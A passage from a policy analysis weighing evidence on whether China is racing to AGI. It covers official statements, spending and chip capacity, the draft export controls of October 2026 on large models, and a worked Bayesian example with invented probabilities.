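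BIGAI was founded to pursue AGI, and newer centres in Chongqing and at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei have "general AI" in their names. Chan argues that these names are evidence against a secret programme, because a government trying to hide a race to AGI would be unlikely to let state laboratories advertise the goal or executives discuss it on podcasts.

That argument has some historical support. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and inferred that they were working on a bomb. Chinese AI researchers still publish openly, which is good evidence against a secret programme large enough to absorb most of the field, though a small one could exist.

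### How soon?

The Chinese government has set target dates of 2027, 2030 and 2035 for adopting AI, but none for a leap in AI capabilities. Chan finds almost no hint in official statements that AGI might be close. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees science policy, has said that China "will not blindly follow trends" or join in unrestrained international competition.

Regulators have also been willing to make companies wait. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but couldn't launch it publicly for months, until the Cyberspace Administration had finished its rules and issued a licence. ChinaTalk's Skeptic takes this as a sign that Beijing values control more than speed. Ding may have been speaking to a foreign audience, as the Believer says, but Baidu's delay was real, and a government that expected AGI within two or three years would have had strong reason to avoid it.

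The Believer also replies that leaders who worry about human extinction must believe in very powerful AI. That reply is stronger now than it was in 2025, because *Qiushi* has since warned Party readers of an intelligence explosion. But leaders can prepare for a danger without expecting it soon. Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, came closer to describing a timetable when he wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that the world was in a transition from weak to strong AI. He didn't say how long the transition would take.

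Many institute scientists think that enlarging today's models won't be enough, which gives them a reason to expect a longer wait. Zhu Songchun's comparison of climbing Everest with reaching the moon suggests that he doesn't expect large models to achieve general intelligence by 2028.

Executives in China tend to avoid the short-term AI forecasts common in the United States. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI business, predicted in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. A senior DeepSeek researcher warned in 2025 that AI could take over human work in 10 to 20 years, and Chan calls even that warning rare. Wu described AGI as certain but gave no date.

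Chan made this comparison in February 2026, and at least one company has sped up since. In July, Tang Jie described to Zhipu's staff a two-year programme on self-improving AI. Although the programme is a plan and not a forecast, its length suggests that Zhipu doesn't expect the work to take decades.

### Would the winner keep the lead?

The argument in Washington for racing depends heavily on the idea that a lead could last. If AI systems could do AI research, the country with the best system could use it to build a better one, and a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could close it. Chan describes this as "race to the bomb" logic and reports that it became one of the main reasons for American controls on chip exports.

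Leading Chinese scientists tend to assume that they can catch up. At the AGI-Next summit, Yao Shunyu of Tencent argued that Chinese teams could copy a proven method and even do better in some areas, as they had with electric cars. Another speaker, Yang Qiang, gave the example of the internet, which began in the United States, though China soon led in consumer services such as the messaging app WeChat.

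So far the record mostly supports them, with the best public Chinese models months behind the best American ones. But the American argument rests on the possibility that AI will speed up its own development, and the comparison with cars fails there because electric cars don't help design their successors. If AI does speed up its own development, a country eight months behind could fall further behind.

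Jamestown has better evidence that China's leaders want to be first in AI generally. Xi called AI a "key strategic lever" for taking the initiative in global technological competition, and Gao called it the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". Neither remark presents AGI as the goal, and Chinese planners talk in similar terms about industrial applications. Chan, who points out that nobody "won" the internet, thinks Beijing sees AI as a technology like the internet or electricity, where the long-term gains go to whoever uses it best.

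The race theory requires that Chinese leaders believe the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting lead. Of the theory's conditions, this is the one its supporters have the least AGI-specific evidence for. They would need a speech or planning document in which a Chinese leader says that coming second would be irreversible. American officials have said this about coming second to China, and some readers may infer that Beijing thinks the same.

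### Money and chips

Spending should be a better test than statements about AGI. ChinaTalk's debate examines several large figures, most of which turn out to be smaller than they first appear. The "AI megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan spent about $300 million across dozens of small research projects. After the Politburo endorsed general AI in 2023, MIIT made it a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 chips each by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

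The largest sum cited by those who believe China is racing to general intelligence is the 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years in the Bank of China's programme of January 2025. That is $28 billion a year, a little over a quarter of the $100 billion a year that the backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, intended to spend. The bank's money also has to cover chips, robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials. Its chairman named computing centres as a priority, so some of the money may help to train large models, but state banks prefer safe loans to proven businesses.

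Companies have spent more boldly. In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend over 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than its total capital spending from 2015 to 2024. That is about $17.5 billion a year. Amazon, Microsoft and Google's combined capital spending in 2024 was $206 billion, nearly 12 times as much, though Amazon's share includes warehouses. Alibaba is straining to compete, but the money does not come from the Chinese state.

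The Believer and the Skeptic disagree most sharply over why China has no computing clusters as large as America's. The Believer blames American export controls and thinks Chinese companies would build them if they had the chips. The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small sites that often stood idle. In the Skeptic's view, China lacks investors who believe in AGI strongly enough to put the chips in one place.

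Newer evidence supports the Believer's view of the shortage. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A training run that took 30 days at Colossus 2 would take about 430 days at Horinger, even if Huawei used the site for nothing else. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips need more power for the same work.

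But a government in a race has more reason to concentrate its chips when they are scarce. Beijing has mostly spread them out, by asking ministries and provinces to use AI everywhere and by promoting servers that each serve a single office. The Skeptic may have underestimated how scarce good chips are, but was right that the state has not concentrated them.

The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for studies of whether to build very large AI computing clusters, and the results could eventually change this assessment. A government that thought AGI was two years away would not begin with a feasibility study in a plan that runs to 2030, but planners don't usually study things they have ruled out. An order to build, with a site, a budget and an owner, would be the clearest sign yet of an official bet on the largest models, though such a cluster could also be used for weather forecasting and drug design.

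### Chan's three indicators in December 2026

Chan suggests watching how Beijing handles chip imports, control of compute and the publication of models. A sudden change in any of them would be a reason to reconsider whether China is racing to general intelligence.

A government racing to AGI would import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as it could get. When Chan wrote in February, China was letting in some American chips while protecting domestic chipmakers. Other policies also put domestic chipmakers ahead of speed. The city of Beijing's compute vouchers, for instance, favour Chinese chips, whereas a city that put speed first would subsidise whichever chips trained a model soonest.

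American restrictions have made this indicator harder to interpret, because either the American or the Chinese government could be responsible if fewer foreign chips reach Chinese laboratories. The indicator can also detect only a short race. A government that expected a 15-year contest and feared that Washington would cut off supplies halfway through would have good reason to protect its own chipmakers now.

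Chan saw no sign in February that the state was taking data centres away from Alibaba or Tencent. Chan cites Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, who describes the planned national computing network as a long-term effort to make scattered computing resources more useful. The five-year plan's central controls on new capacity are mainly meant to prevent waste. The state has also become a part-owner of DeepSeek, which gives it influence over one laboratory without pooling chips across companies.

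Chan's test would detect a Chinese Manhattan Project, but it could miss a race that the state pursued through companies. American laboratories compete to build AGI without central control of their data centres, and no one concludes from this that the United States isn't racing. Beijing could likewise try to win by giving Alibaba and Moonshot cheap power, loans and contracts while leaving them in charge of their own chips.

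Model publication has changed the most since February. Chan expected that a government in a race would push companies towards closed models, and observed that the leading Chinese laboratories were still publishing their strongest ones. Moonshot still does, while Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. That was a company decision with an obvious commercial motive, but in October the government proposed its own rules.

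### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. They cover medicine, solar power and AI, which accounts for 23 of them. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, counts six of the 23 that the ministries would ban from export and 17 that they would restrict.

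The bans include AI that writes and mutates malicious code by itself, large models trained on the state's most sensitive data, and agents built for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The restricted list includes AI that helps find software flaws and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, designs for advanced AI chips and flash memory.

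Reports disagree about which large models would need a licence. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes models trained on "important data" that also have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. The law firm, which worked from the ministries' annex, treats important data as a separate matter. So does ChinaTalk (2026), whose writers spent three days on the draft. In their reading, a model's core technology falls under the controls if the model meets any one of three tests:

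- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It is at a "global leading" level, meaning that it is in the top ten worldwide on a recognised ranking.

Suppose a model has 2.4 trillion parameters, took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, ranks 15th and contains no important data. Its developer could export it freely under the newspaper's version, but would need a licence under the other reading because of the model's size alone. The second reading is more likely to be right, since two close analyses of the draft agree on it.

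Important data means information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. A model of any size trained on it would need a licence, with two exceptions. The first is for data that anyone can lawfully obtain. The second is for important data that makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data, provided that it doesn't greatly improve the country's core technology in the field, the developer takes security measures and the model doesn't reproduce it in its answers.

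No Chinese model would meet the compute test yet. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The same threshold had already appeared in a 2023 order by President Biden and in California's law on advanced AI, so the ministries may have borrowed it rather than based it on a prediction. Four models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, meet the size test, and more soon will, because Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

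The ranking test is the vaguest. Its criteria include training efficiency, safety and how often people use a model, and the ministries do not name a ranking body. An efficiently trained, popular model of middling ability could qualify.

The ministry's published answers to reporters, reproduced by IT之家, explain that the controls apply when restricted technology moves out of China. Selling the use of a model is different from handing over the model:

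| What a Chinese company does with a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use it online while it runs in China | Outside the controls |
| Puts a small version on phones or other devices | Outside the controls |
| Runs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
| Gives the weights to a foreign customer to run | Ordinary export licence |

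The ministry promises to issue automatic licences almost instantly. Technology that is already public would be exempt, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

Since 16 October companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports that they had begun but not completed, as The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) emphasises. Registration gives the ministry information and is separate from the proposed licences, none of which companies need until the final catalogue takes effect. Public comments closed on 15 November, but the ministries set no date for that catalogue. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 19 days after the registration duty began, so the new system hasn't stopped open releases.

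The ministry says the AI controls are meant to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and that they target no country. ChinaTalk thinks the entries on large models mainly protect intellectual property. Companies must now register any change that puts listed technology under foreign control. ChinaTalk connects this requirement with Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Chinese regulators later had the deal reversed. There was a precedent in 2020, when Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue while the Trump administration was trying to force a sale of TikTok.

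The draft also departs from the catalogue's recent use. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) interprets an earlier addition, on making lithium-ion batteries, as a sign of confidence that China led the world in them. China doesn't lead in large models by most tests, so a fear of losing companies and engineers to richer foreign buyers explains the rules better than confidence does.

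The evidence that China is racing to general intelligence is mixed. The government is building a system that could keep China's best models at home, as it would want in a race. But it would automatically approve open releases, which give every foreign rival a complete copy, while making it harder to sell a model to a single customer. If Beijing replaced automatic licences with case-by-case ones, that would be strong evidence that it had begun to see its models as a strategic lead to protect.

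### How far the evidence should move a reader

Even an observation that looks decisive is weak evidence if it would be nearly as likely whether or not China was racing. An example with invented numbers shows how to account for this. "Racing" here means that the leadership meets all four conditions.

Beijing has left private data centres alone, which is evidence against a race if a racing government would be less likely to do so. For example, a reader might start out thinking that a race is 30% likely, that a racing government would leave the data centres alone half the time, and that a government with other priorities would do so 90% of the time. In 100 such cases, Beijing would be racing in 30 and would leave the data centres alone in 15 of those. It would also leave them alone in 63 of the other 70. The chance that it is racing therefore falls to 15 in 78, or 19%.

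A change in Chan's indicators would be much stronger evidence than no change. On the same assumptions, Beijing would take over the data centres in 15 of the racing Chinas and only seven of the others, so news of a takeover would raise the reader's estimate from 30% to 15 in 22, or 68%.

With several observations, it is easier to use odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if racing ÷ chance if not racing)

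| Observation | Chance if racing | Chance if not | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five-year plan asks officials only to "explore" general AI | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.63 |
| Beijing limits imports of advanced American chips | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| The state leaves private data centres alone | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
| The draft rules approve open releases automatically | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| A leading Chinese site has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
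| Company leaders name AGI as their goal | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.13 |
| A Party journal warns of an intelligence explosion | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.50 |

The site in Horinger barely changes the estimate, because a shortage of chips would keep it small whether or not China is racing to AGI. Company leaders' statements also change it little, since the leaders have commercial reasons to talk about AGI whatever the government wants. Multiplying all seven likelihood ratios gives about 0.21. This lowers the odds from 0.43 (30 to 70) to about 0.09, so the probability falls from 30% to about 8%.

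That fall is probably too large. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the observations are independent of one another once we know whether China is racing, but some of them have a common cause. A general preference for domestic industry, for example, could explain both the limits on chip imports and the encouragement of open Chinese models. If the five observations that count against a race together carry only as much weight as the strongest one alone, the estimate falls only from 30% to 29%. A sensible estimate lies between these extremes.

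Readers can change the numbers to fit their own views. Someone who agrees with Jamestown may think that Chinese leaders would choose the same cautious wording whether or not they were racing, which makes the ratio for the five-year plan 1 and raises the 8% to 13%. Someone who starts at 60% instead of 30% ends at 24%. Both would still end less confident that China is racing than they began, unless they thought a racing government would be just as likely to limit chip imports and leave the data centres alone as one that wasn't.
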